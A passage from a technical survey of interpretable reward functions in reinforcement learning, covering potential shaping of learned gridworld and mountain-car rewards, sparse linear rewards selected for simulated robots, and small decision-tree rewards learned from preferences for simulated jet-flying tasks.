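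Unlike in the three-state example, the L1 search does not replace Goal with a penalty on dawdling, because an open grid offers many more ways to dawdle. Suppose a corner goal gives a reward of 1 on arrival and ends the episode, with γ at 0.9. The original L1 total is 2, because the agent can enter the corner from two squares. Setting Φ to the best return available from each square would remove both rewards, but it would add penalties totalling about 21 for moving away from the goal or staying put.

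### Gridworld rewards learned from data

Jenner and Gleave had put a simple reward into each of these classes, but a learned reward's class may not contain one. They trained rewards for Goal and Path using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and, separately, the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues. AIRL trains a policy and a reward together, here on demonstrations from an expert policy. For the comparison method, they computed preferences from the true reward instead of collecting them from people.

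The results were much worse. The rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after the search. The goal square tended to stand out somewhat more than before, but neither version was easy to understand. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true ones, and shaping could not remove the difference.

Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that the learned rewards were wrong, rather than complicated versions of the right ones. This inference is strong in a gridworld because a shaped copy of Goal belongs to the same class as Goal, so the search should lead to the same clean picture from either one. When Φ is a table, the L1 objective also has no local minima that aren't global, so gradient descent can't get stuck in one.

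The noise survives partly because the potential has too few free parameters to cancel it all. A 10 × 10 grid has 460 transitions (360 moves between neighbouring squares and 100 ways of staying put), while the potential has only 100 numbers. If the learned reward has unrelated errors on all 460 transitions, the search can cancel about 100 of them exactly and has to leave the rest.

The AIRL result is more surprising, given the theory. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a fully trained AIRL network recovers the optimal *advantage*, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In a deterministic environment, the advantage is r + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the best return available from each state. This is a shaped copy of the true reward, and in the three-state example it is the penalty on dawdling. Ideal AIRL training would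 therefore have produced rewards that the search could simplify, so the actual training evidently fell short of the ideal.

The noisy pictures don't show how much of the error would affect behaviour. Some of it may be harmless in the environment being studied, and a larger equivalence class could remove it, but the guarantee would no longer hold in every environment. Jenner and Gleave suggest that partial knowledge of the dynamics might make a larger class safe.

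In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows that an agent in a gridworld cannot jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are or how often a move fails. They prove that potential shaping is still the only term this designer can add to any reward without risking a change in the best policies. The proof assumes that, wherever a state has several possible successors, different actions could lead to them. To use a larger class of reward transformations, the designer has to know more, such as the exact transition probabilities that S'-redistribution requires.

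### Mountain car

Mountain car has only two state variables, position and speed, but both are continuous, so no picture can show every transition. Jenner and Gleave instead plotted the reward step by step over five episodes of expert driving and computed the cost on transitions from the same source.

The first tests used shaped versions of the true reward. With two linear potentials, the logarithmic sparsity and smoothness costs recovered the true reward except for a constant added at every step. With a third, more complex potential, the logarithmic costs still simplified the reward considerably, and the L1 versions appeared to do worse.

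They then trained two reward networks on artificial comparisons between clips. One learned from preferences based on the true reward, and the other from preferences based on the true reward shaped by its optimal value function, which gives the best return available from each state. The shaping imitates human judges, who often give credit for progress before the task is complete.

The search made both learned rewards easier to read, especially the one trained on shaped preferences, and the sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost. Both curves stayed noisy, however. Jenner and Gleave again conclude that the remaining noise is probably error in the learned rewards, since the same search had produced noise-free curves from shaped copies of the true reward. They judged the new curves easier to understand by looking at the plots themselves and did not test this on users.

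### What changes with more variables

If each state variable is divided into ten values, mountain car has 100 states, CartPole has 10,000, and a robot with ten variables has ten billion. A reader can inspect only a sample of a space that large, and expert trajectories are a narrow sample. In the maze reward Mirage, for example, a remote spot is worth more than the goal. The simplified reward would have the same flaw, because it is equivalent to the original, but a plot along a route that never reaches that spot would look normal.

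The same reward can also produce different explanations, because the sampled transitions affect which equivalent reward the search selects. In the three-state example, an expert goes from A to B to G and never stays put. If the sample contains only those two transitions, Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1 reduce the cost to zero. The plot would be a flat line, because all the penalties fall on transitions outside the sample. If the sample contained each staying transition more than about five times as often as each move, the original reward would have the lowest L1 cost.

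A sufficiently flexible potential can flatten any reward in this way, sensible or not, along a path that never repeats a state. Setting Φ(s) = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') at each state, working backwards from the end of the episode, makes the simplified reward zero at every step on the path. In the gridworld, the potential had only 100 values to account for 460 transitions, but on a sampled path through a continuous space, where states rarely repeat exactly, it can have one free value for every transition.

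Small networks and linear functions are too inflexible to do this perfectly, which is probably part of why the mountain car plots kept their structure. The noise left in such a plot therefore depends on the potential's flexibility as well as on the quality of the learned reward. A clean plot is weaker evidence of a good reward in mountain car than in a gridworld. Including transitions from many kinds of behaviour would help, because several routes through the same region constrain the potential.

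Any sample also reflects a choice about how to weight transitions. Jenner and colleagues observe that equal weights are a fairly natural default for a finite list of transitions, but that in a continuous space they depend on how the states are described. Weighting all speeds equally, for example, does not weight all kinetic energies equally. In work on distances between rewards, Nyanhongo and colleagues define a *relative shaping error* to measure how much shaping remains when a standard form is computed from an incomplete sample.

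The potential becomes harder to learn. To undo shaping by an optimal value function, Φ has to reproduce that function with the opposite sign. As with the values that STARC needs, this could take nearly as much work as training a policy. The simplified reward is also a longer formula than the original, because it adds a second network that nobody reads. Readers can ignore the second network when they want to know which policies the reward favours, but they cannot tell from a messy plot whether the learned reward is faulty or the potential is badly fitted.

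No published work appears to test the method on anything larger than mountain car. Jenner and Gleave presented it at a workshop in 2021. In 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cited it as its only example of rewriting a reward into an equivalent, readable form, and reported no larger application.

The closest later work, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), studied reward networks for CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns 10 and everything else earns 0. The networks took the screen before and after each move as input and were trained directly on the true reward, which was non-zero on only 0.93% of transitions. Filan didn't try potential shaping, which would have had little to remove because the reward was already very sparse.

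Filan's tools exposed faults but still did not give a clear picture of what the networks were computing. One network had an average squared error of 0.046 on test data, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the mean reward. Yet when Filan generated images to maximise its output, they contained random-looking shapes, and the network predicted rewards of between 200 and 1,200 for them. The networks also gave high rewards to random pixels, and editing images could make them give no reward when the character reached the coin. With pixel inputs, a reader can know that only a few transitions have non-zero rewards without knowing what those transitions have in common.

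### Designing a sparse reward that is still easy to learn from

Jenner and Gleave's simplified reward is only for people to read. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) presents ExpRD, a method for designing a sparse reward that an agent would also train on. ExpRD starts from a known reward that is non-zero only at goals and a policy already known to be optimal, so it is useful for teaching a task rather than for checking what a network has learned.

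They enforce sparsity by allowing at most B states besides the goals to have non-zero rewards. Within that limit, they maximise *informativeness*, which is high when an agent can identify bad actions by looking only a few steps ahead. Under the original three-state reward, staying in A and moving both give an immediate reward of 0. Under the penalty on dawdling, staying gives −0.09 and moving gives 0, so the immediate rewards differ by as much as the two actions' long-run values.

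The reward with the lowest L1 cost in that example is therefore also as informative as possible by this measure. Devidze and colleagues place rewards shaped by the optimal value function, like this one, at the dense and less interpretable extreme, because in a larger task they are non-zero in most states. Devidze and colleagues count the states with non-zero reward, while Jenner and Gleave add up the magnitudes of the rewards, so the same reward can look sparse by one measure and dense by the other.

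ExpRD builds its list of states greedily. It tries adding each remaining state, works out the most informative reward for the enlarged list, keeps the state that helps most, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Constraints ensure that any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original. This guarantee is weaker than that of potential shaping because it covers only the environment the reward was designed for, and the ranking of the other policies may change.

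One test of ExpRD used a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, where the original reward was 10 for a single action at the goal. A hand-made reward on five chosen squares led the agent to a suboptimal policy. This no longer happened when ExpRD set the values on the same five squares. The agent learned about as well when ExpRD chose the squares itself and used only three. Shaping by the optimal value function made learning trivially easy, but it put non-zero rewards all over the grid.

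In their second task, which was continuous, an agent on a line had to pick up a key near one end and then reach a goal near the other. ExpRD could not handle the full set of positions, so the researchers divided the line into 20 segments, which gave 40 states when each segment was counted with and without the key. They designed a reward for those states and applied it to the original task. The agent failed to learn from the original reward but learned well from the ExpRD reward with a budget of five states. One of the ExpRD reward's high values was for picking up the key, which a reader can easily recognise as a subgoal.

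Dividing up a line is easy, but tasks involving a robot or a screen of pixels would need a good grouping of states before the method could start. Devidze and colleagues also say that scaling further requires a formulation that avoids listing every constraint, since the number of constraints grows with the number of states and actions. Later work has mostly pursued faster learning. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) adapt the reward to the learner's current policy. In the version in Devidze's dissertation, which uses the same two kinds of task, learners with different starting policies receive different rewards, and these change during training. Anyone reading the rewards therefore has to follow a series of functions for each learner.

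## Sparse linear rewards for simulated robots

A simulated robot almost never passes through the same state twice, so listing the few transitions with non-zero reward would explain little. A formula covers every state at once. The simplest useful kind is the weighted sum of features common in inverse reinforcement learning:

R(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θ_Kφ_K(s)

Each φ is a feature, and each θ is the weight on a feature. A feature can be a square or a product, so "linear" describes only how the features combine. If most weights are zero, the reward has feature sparsity.

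The rewards along a trajectory τ add up to θ·φ(τ), where φ(τ) holds the total of each feature. Two policies with the same average feature totals therefore earn the same average return under any weights θ. This makes linear rewards convenient for imitating an expert, but it also means an imitator can succeed with the wrong weights.

### Where the L1 penalty falls

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used an L1 penalty to choose among the many rewards that fit an expert. The penalty applied to a table of state rewards, not to feature weights, so it encouraged output sparsity. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) restate the method in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It chooses the table R that maximises

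(sum over states of the expert action's lead over the next best action) − λ Σ|R(s)|

while keeping the expert's policy optimal and every reward below a fixed limit. Roughly speaking, a state keeps its reward only if each unit placed there adds more than λ to the total lead. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* shows an example from the original paper in which a single state has a reward, and notes that raising λ makes the reward simpler.

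For tasks with infinitely many states, Ng and Russell replaced the table with a weighted sum of features. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bound on the size of these weights, separate from the penalty on the table. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) do apply an L1 bound to feature weights, and remark that such regularisation promotes sparse, "simple" cost functions.

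Komanduru and Honorio also proposed their own version, which finds the table with the smallest L1 total that still gives the expert's action a fixed lead in every state. They proved that when the learner has to estimate the environment's dynamics, the number of samples needed grows as n² log(nk)/β², where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and β is small if some alternative is nearly as good as the expert's action. In their test with five states and five actions, β was about 0.0032, so this expression comes to about 8 million. The result guarantees that the expert's policy will be optimal under the learned reward, but not that the reward will be non-zero in the right states.

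### Weights from maximum entropy

*Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, is a common way to fit feature weights. It assumes that an expert takes better trajectories more often, without always taking the best one:

P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) sums the numerator over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities add up to 1. When there are only two trajectories to choose from, the probability formula is the Bradley-Terry formula.

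The algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It trains a policy on the current weights, raises the weight of each feature whose average total is higher in the expert's demonstrations than in the policy's behavior, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals match.

Suppose a robot can move 0, 1 or 2 metres, distance is the only feature, and the expert averages 1.5 metres. With a weight of 0, all three distances are equally likely and the average is 1, so the weight goes up. At a weight of 0.83, the probabilities are 12%, 27% and 62%, and the average is 1.5. A model that assumed a perfect expert could not explain why the robot ever moved less than 2 metres. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers a closely related method, notes that allowing for such lapses is important when modelling people, who often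 act suboptimally in complex tasks.

### Choosing features without knowing the reward

Maximum entropy learning needs a list of features, which designers usually pick by hand. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun) still needs a supplied list, but its algorithm learns how relevant each feature is. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) generates the candidates automatically. It uses every state variable, every square and every product of two different variables, which gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates for d variables. A policy that matches the expert's average on all of these also matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states.

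They then have to choose a few candidates without knowing the reward. If the maximum entropy formula holds, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability equals its return minus a constant. The probability can therefore serve as a *pseudo-label* for the unknown reward.

Baimukashev and colleagues estimate this probability with *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell-shaped bump on every recorded state. A state's estimated density is the average height of the bumps at that point, and a trajectory's pseudo-label is the sum of the log densities of its states. In a pendulum task, an expert that starts near the top stays among upright states, which are common in the data. One that starts at the bottom first swings through rarer states, so it gets a lower label and also earns less reward. But states can also be common because they are unavoidable, as when a running robot has to bend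 its legs even if bending isn't rewarded.

Finally, they rank the candidates by *F-statistic*, which measures how well a single feature predicts the labels. For N trajectories and a correlation ρ between the feature's totals and the labels,

F = (N − 2)ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

so the ranking depends only on the size of the correlation. The highest-ranked features go on to maximum entropy learning, which sets their weights. The sparsity comes from this cut-off, and the method uses no L1 penalty.

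In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) made three changes to the earlier method for use on robots. They added cubic terms to the candidate features. They based the labels on the estimated probability of each state given the previous one, whereas the earlier labels ignored the order of states. They also briefly trained a policy to produce mediocre trajectories, and labelled these with random values from the lowest tenth of the expert range. This last step favours features that distinguish good control of the robot from bad, and may account for much of the selection, but they do not report results without it.

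### From pendulums to robots

The earlier study used three standard control tasks. On CartPole, where a perfect score is 500, a policy trained on the selected features scored 455, compared with 115 using all 14 candidates and 93 using hand-picked features. On the other two tasks, selection made little difference to the score but brought the distribution of states closer to the expert's. On Pendulum, the policy scored −217 with the selected features and −221 with all nine candidates. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that loses a point for every step until it reaches a target height, the policy scored −135 with the selected features and −132 with all candidates, against about −74 for a policy trained on the true reward.

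CartPole's true reward is +1 at every step. No weighted sum of these features can equal that reward, but a policy trained on the learned reward balanced the pole.

The robot study used four simulated machines: Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) and Ant (four legs). Their true reward functions mainly encourage forward movement and penalise large torques. The expert data came from policies trained on these rewards, with 100 trajectories for Hopper and 150 for each of the others. The table gives average returns under the true reward. GAIL, like AIRL, is an adversarial method that learns by distinguishing the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

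| Robot | State variables | Terms in the reward | Expert | Selected features | All state variables as features | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 10 | 2,901 | 2,110 | 1,222 | 1,289 | 628 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 16 | 4,242 | 3,108 | 1,157 | 1,856 | 872 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12 | 6,806 | 5,514 | 4,923 | 5,264 | 2,186 |
| Ant | 27 | 20 | 1,970 | 2,236 | 1,681 | −1,189 | −389 |

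The selected features reached 73% to 81% of the expert's return on the first three robots. On Ant they scored higher than the expert, but both scores varied by more than 900 between runs. The selected features beat AIRL by less than 5% on HalfCheetah and by a large margin on the other robots. Baimukashev and colleagues attribute this lead to the small amount of data, since adversarial methods usually need a lot. AIRL's negative scores on Ant suggest its training failed there.

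They compare their 10 to 20 weights with 609 parameters in the adversarial methods' reward network, and give the same number for all four robots. A network with 17 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output has 609 parameters, which fits Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The same network would have 417 parameters for Hopper and 929 for Ant, so the linear reward is far smaller in every case.

The formula is simple by design, however, and is not a simplified version of that network. Baimukashev and colleagues compared it with the true reward, not with a complex learned one. Explaining an existing reward network this way should be easier in one respect, because the network can score any state and pseudo-labels would be unnecessary.

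For HalfCheetah, they also found a correlation of 0.78 between the total learned reward and the total true reward of the 150 expert trajectories. The learned reward therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation in true reward among these trajectories. All of them came from a competent policy, so the correlation doesn't cover falls or odd ways of moving, and the narrow range of behaviour may have lowered it.

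A short formula should be easy to edit, and the paper tested this by changing the weight on HalfCheetah's forward speed. Doubling the weight led to an average speed of 0.17 (±0.18) and halving it led to 0.09 (±0.08), in units the paper doesn't give. Both changes were in the expected direction from the comparison speed of 0.12, but the spreads were wide, and the comparison speed came from the expert rather than from a policy trained on the unedited formula. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the two edited formulas, where a fourfold difference in the weight went with roughly a twofold difference in speed.

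### Reading the HalfCheetah formula

The learned reward for HalfCheetah is

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

The reward fits on two lines, but a reader has to look up what each numbered variable measures, as with the Hopper reward that a language model wrote as code for Sapora and colleagues. Some terms are easy to understand after that. Here s₈ is forward speed, so 1.59s₈ rewards going faster, and s₉ is vertical speed, so −1.24s₉² penalises bouncing.

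The product 0.57s₁₁s₈ is harder to interpret. A reader can calculate its effect but would struggle to explain why anyone should want it. It multiplies forward speed by the angular velocity of the rear thigh, so the reward for speed depends on that angular velocity. Baimukashev and colleagues standardised the features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the other variables are at their averages, one extra unit of speed adds 2.16 to the reward when the thigh's angular velocity is one standard deviation above average and 1.02 when it is one below. At three below, each extra unit of speed reduces the reward by 0.12.

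Some of the other terms cannot be interpreted even in this way. For example, −0.83s₀s₂s₆ multiplies the body's height by the angles of the rear thigh and front shin, so raising any one of them can increase or decrease the reward, depending on the other two.

Baimukashev and colleagues describe s₂ and s₁₆ as angular velocities whose negative weights match the true reward's penalty on torque. In the simulator's standard list of variables, s₂ is an angle. Both variables also appear only in products, which can be positive or negative, whereas a penalty on effort would normally use a square. They also call s₉ an angular velocity. Outside readers will probably misread a 12-term formula too if the people who built the method can.

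The cubic terms also grow quickly outside the range of the data. If the body rotates three standard deviations faster than average while the front thigh's angle is two standard deviations above average, the term 1.03s₁₀²s₅ adds 18.5. The main speed term adds only 3.2 when the robot runs two standard deviations faster than average. The expert presumably never combined that rotation with that thigh angle, so its trajectories give little reason to expect a sensible reward there.

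### What grows with the number of variables

HalfCheetah's formula contains products of three different variables, so the candidate list evidently includes cubic cross terms. The number of products of up to three variables, allowing repeats, is

C(d + 3, 3) − 1

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. This gives 363 candidates for Hopper, 1,139 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 4,059 for Ant. Stopping at quadratic terms would give 77, 170 and 405.

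With so many candidates, some will correlate with the labels by chance. If all 4,059 candidates for Ant were independent noise, the best 20 would still have correlations of about 0.23 or more with the labels of 150 trajectories. Useful features can have lower correlations than that. If the label is the difference between two features that have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the two together predict it perfectly, but each has a correlation of only 0.22 with it. A method that ranks features one at a time would probably drop both. Baimukashev and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking ignores interactions between features. Maximum entropy learning takes these into account later, but only for the features that the ranking kept.

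The labels also get worse. With the best choice of bump width, the squared error of a kernel density estimate typically shrinks as N^(−4/(4+d)) for N data points in d dimensions. CartPole has four dimensions, so halving this error takes four times as much data. For the robots, the method estimates the density of two consecutive states together, which doubles the number of dimensions. Halving the error then takes about 90 times as much data for Hopper and 23,000 times as much for Ant. The actual increase may be smaller, because a running robot repeats its gait and stays in a small part of the space.

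Methods that avoid density estimates also have trouble with high dimensions. Kamoutsi and colleagues check their learned cost at randomly sampled combinations of state and action, and the number of samples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the dimension of that space. Hopper has 14 dimensions, including three for actions, so halving the tolerated error multiplies the required number of samples by 2¹⁴, or 16,384. For Ant, which has 35 dimensions, the factor is about 34 billion. Kamoutsi and colleagues consider their approach attractive for small to medium-sized problems, and suggest that sampling the states and actions the expert visits might scale better.

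### When an L1 penalty finds the right features

An L1 penalty weighs all the candidates together, so it can keep a pair of features that only work jointly. Statisticians have worked out when it selects the right ones in ordinary linear regression, where each example has a known label. The standard conditions are:

- The true features are among the candidates, and none of them is a combination of the others.
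- There are enough examples. For k true features among K independent, normally distributed candidates, Martin Wainwright showed in 2009 that the threshold is roughly 2k log(K − k).
- Each true weight is large enough to stand out from the noise.
- No irrelevant feature is too similar to the true ones. If the best prediction of an irrelevant feature from the true features has weights whose absolute values add up to less than 1, the condition holds.

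Suppose two true features are uncorrelated and both have positive weights, and an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each. Predicting the irrelevant feature from the true ones takes a weight of 0.6 on each, or 1.2 in total. One unit of weight on the irrelevant feature can then replace 1.2 units on the true ones, so using the irrelevant feature lowers the penalty, however much data there is.

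The robot tasks fit all four conditions poorly. Torque, which the true rewards penalise, isn't among the state variables. If the selected features were the true ones, the threshold would be about 117 examples for Hopper and 332 for Ant, compared with 100 and 150 expert trajectories. Polynomial features are also strongly correlated with one another. If s and t are independent, normally distributed variables, s has a correlation of 0.77 with s³ and 0.58 with st². A feature like s₀²s₈ can therefore rank highly just because forward speed, s₈, matters, and HalfCheetah's formula contains both s₈ and s₀²s₈.

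Candidates sometimes overlap exactly, as in Pendulum, where the state includes the cosine and sine of the angle and their squares always add up to 1. Over episodes of equal length, the totals of the two squares have a correlation of −1 and therefore the same F-statistic, so which one the method keeps is arbitrary. More generally, when candidates are nearly interchangeable, a slightly different set of demonstrations can produce a different formula that fits about as well.

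In inverse reinforcement learning, some features barely affect which behaviour is best, a difficulty that regression doesn't have. For a joint angle q with angular velocity v, the product qv is approximately the rate at which q²/2 changes. Adding qv to the reward is nearly the same as potential shaping, so demonstrations provide very little evidence about its weight. An L1 penalty would tend to set that weight to zero, which shortens the formula but doesn't show that the true weight was zero.

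### Identifying rewards that change over time

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) prove a stronger result in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, using a different kind of sparsity. They consider rewards that can change during an episode, such as those of an animal that explores, gets thirsty and then goes home. A reward is sparse here if it rarely switches, however many features it depends on.

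Shehab and colleagues' algorithm takes an expert's exact maximum entropy policy and the environment's dynamics, and finds a reward sequence with the fewest switches that explains the policy. It works backwards from the end of the episode, extending each interval until no constant reward can explain the expert's behaviour throughout it. In a gridworld with 25 squares and five actions, one time step gives 125 equations for 150 unknowns (125 rewards and 25 state values), so many rewards fit. Two steps with the same reward give 250 equations for 175 unknowns, which usually have no solution if the true reward has changed. They prove that this greedy search is optimal and runs in polynomial time, so it doesn't need the L1 approximation that problems of this kind usually require.

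They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, without being given the features. They write the reward at each time step as a column of a matrix, whose *rank* is the smallest possible number of features. Minimising rank is hard, so they minimise the *nuclear norm* instead, much as one minimises the L1 norm instead of the number of non-zero entries. They don't prove that this finds the fewest features. In the gridworld, the method recovered two features, one for the home square and one for the water, and the learned reward also worked well in grids with new obstacles.

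The recovered features were recognisable partly because Shehab and colleagues aligned them with the true ones before plotting. Any two independent mixtures of the features can generate the same rewards, but a pair such as "home plus water" and "home minus water" is harder to understand. Someone who didn't already know the true features would have to find a readable pair.

The algorithm for switches needs a lot of data when it has only demonstrations. With 8 million trajectories, it found all five switches in each of ten test rewards. With 1 million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. It never found too many, because it looks for the simplest reward consistent with the data. A learned reward can therefore look simple just because there was too little data to reveal its complexity.

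## Small decision trees as rewards for aircraft handling

A weighted sum represents sudden changes in reward poorly. No weighted sum of the temperature and its square gives the thermostat's reward, which is 1 between 68°F and 72°F and 0 outside. Two yes-or-no questions define it exactly: is the room below 68°F, and if not, is it above 72°F? A *reward tree* arranges such questions in branches. Each question compares one feature with a threshold, and the answers lead to a *leaf*, which holds a single reward. A reader can check any reward by following one path through the tree.

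### Fitting a tree to an existing reward

In 2019, Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees to existing reward functions, though the trees may disagree with the originals. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as ranking the features in two ways. *Gini importance* measures how much the tree's questions about each feature improve its fit across all states. *LIME*, a general-purpose explanation tool, varies a single input and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Russell and Santos claimed that if the two rankings correlate well, users can trust these features as explanations of the reward.

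This check could catch the missing vase penalty in the kitchen example. Suppose a tree is fitted to the original reward on the recorded data by always adding the split that most reduces the squared error. Even with seven leaves, every split is on the number of cups, because broken vases are so rare. LIME would show that breaking the vase changes the reward by 20, so the two rankings would disagree. But the rankings can also agree when the tree's thresholds or rewards are wrong, because the check compares only the order of the features.

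### Growing a tree from comparisons

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) makes the tree simple by design, learning it directly from comparisons. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refines the method and applies it to a simulated fast jet. The refined method has four steps.

It first estimates a return g for each whole flight by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the comparisons.

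It then spreads these returns over the leaves of a tree. Every step in a flight of T steps gets an equal share, g/T. A leaf's reward is the average share of the steps that fall in it:

leaf reward = (n₁g₁/T₁ + n₂g₂/T₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

where n₁ is the number of steps that flight 1 spends in the leaf, and so on. Suppose three flights of 20 steps have estimated returns of 40, 20 and 0, which gives shares of 2, 1 and 0 per step. A leaf containing four steps from the first flight, two from the second and three from the third has a reward of (8 + 2 + 0) / 9, or about 1.1.

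Giving every moment of a flight equal credit is crude, because the worst moment of an excellent flight gets as much as the best. Bewley and Lecue had also tried using least squares to choose leaf rewards that added up to the estimated returns. This gave extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had entered, sometimes for a single step.

The third step grows the tree from a single leaf. The algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every feature at every threshold the data can distinguish, and keeps the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted preferences. A prediction is correct only if the preferred flight has the higher total reward. Bewley and Lecue originally chose splits that reduced the variance of the shares within each leaf, which is faster to compute but only loosely related to predicting preferences. The algorithm has to search because yes-or-no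 questions have no slope for gradient descent to follow. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) uses softened trees, which do have a slope. The tree stops growing when it reaches 100 leaves or when no single split helps, even if two splits together would.

Finally, the algorithm prunes the tree by removing questions one at a time until only one leaf is left. Of all the trees along the way, it keeps the one with the lowest value of

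share of preferences wrongly predicted + 0.005 × number of leaves

With 1,000 preferences, an extra leaf therefore has to correct more than five of them to be worth keeping.

### Three flying tasks and 30 features

The agent flies its jet for 20 to 25 steps of about one second each. In *Follow*, it turns to join a second jet flying in a straight line. In *Chase*, it pursues an erratically moving jet while staying above a safe altitude. In *Land*, it approaches a runway.

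The raw description of one transition has 78 numbers: 37 for the state before, four for the controls and 37 for the state after. The tree chooses from 30 features based on these numbers, including the distance between the jets, altitude, roll angle and g-force. Bewley and colleagues devised the features by hand after consulting engineers with experience of aerospace simulation and control. They call the tasks high-dimensional, but 30 is far fewer than the 4,059 automatically generated candidate features for the Ant robot.

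Hand-made features help a tree in particular, because each question tests only one of them. The distance between two jets depends on six coordinates, so a tree that used raw positions would need many questions to approximate "closer than 43". The list also includes every quantity in the true rewards. The true reward for Chase, for example, is

R = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

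where the line-of-sight error is the angle between the direction the agent's jet is pointing and the direction of the other jet.

The preferences came from an *oracle*, a program with access to the true reward that always chose the flight with the higher return. It compared each new flight with about five earlier ones, giving 1,000 preferences across 200 flights. After each flight, the algorithm grew a new tree from scratch, because extending the old one tended to preserve poor early splits.

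The agent chose its controls by planning ten steps ahead with a model of the jet's dynamics. On the Follow task, a standard agent without such a model needed about 50,000 flights to do as well. Training took nine hours instead of an hour or less, and a human rater would have spent most of those nine hours waiting.

### How well the trees trained an agent

Bewley and colleagues summarise performance with the *oracle regret ratio*:

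(return using the true reward − return using the learned reward) / (return using the true reward − return of a random policy)

All returns are calculated with the true reward. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and 1 means it did no better than random control. The ratio can be negative because the agent plans imperfectly, and some rewards are easier to plan with than the true one.

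The table gives the median of ten runs, with the best run in brackets. The neural network had three layers of 256 units and learned from preferences collected in the same way.

| Task | Features in the true reward | Neural network | Tree split by wrong preferences | Tree split by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3 | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | 4 | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
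| Land | 13 | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

With the new splitting rule, trees of about 20 leaves typically lost between 4% and 12% of the gap between the true reward and random control, while the networks lost almost nothing. The new rule had a better median than the variance rule on every task, though the difference on Land was small.

On Follow and Land, the trees whose splits were chosen to reduce wrongly predicted preferences matched the oracle's preferences more accurately than the networks did, but they trained worse agents. Agreement scores were misleading in the same way in the kitchen example.

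Neither the trees nor the networks performed much worse with a quarter as many preferences or flights. Wrong answers from the oracle also caused no major drop in performance until they made up about 20% of the total. The gap between the two kinds of reward usually narrowed as conditions got harder.

### Reading the Chase tree

In Bewley and colleagues' study, the Chase tree with the lowest regret ratio has 17 leaves and uses all four features of the true reward. One of its rules is at an altitude of 50, exactly where the true reward's large penalty begins. An agent trained on this tree went below 50 in only eight of 500 flights.

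The evidence for the altitude rule came from very few steps. One low-altitude leaf contains only 30 of about 4,000 steps, all from four flights. Those flights spent seven or eight steps there on average, and each lost roughly 750 points under the true reward as a result. In 49 comparisons, one flight had entered this leaf and the other had entered the neighbouring leaf above the threshold, and the oracle always preferred the flight that had stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. Comparing whole flights can therefore reveal a rare penalty if it is large enough to decide the comparison. A reader can also trace the leaf's low reward back to those comparisons, which would be hard with a network.

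But the altitude rule may not cover every case. Another leaf includes several steps with very low true rewards, and Bewley and colleagues suggest splitting it again, perhaps at an altitude of 50.

The tree's lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so its distance rules don't distinguish a jet at the ideal distance of 20 from one 43 away, although the true reward differs by 23 points per step. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few comparisons depended on this difference, and that choosing more informative pairs might help.

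The tree also uses features that are absent from the true reward. For example, one rule penalises moving away from the other jet. The paper describes this as a sign of *causal confusion*, in which a learner rewards something that merely accompanies good behaviour. The rule may still have been useful, because it penalises the agent for going the wrong way before the distance crosses a threshold. The tree's regret ratio was just below zero, so its agent did slightly better than one using the true reward. But someone reading the tree to learn the oracle's preferences would wrongly conclude that closing speed mattered in itself.

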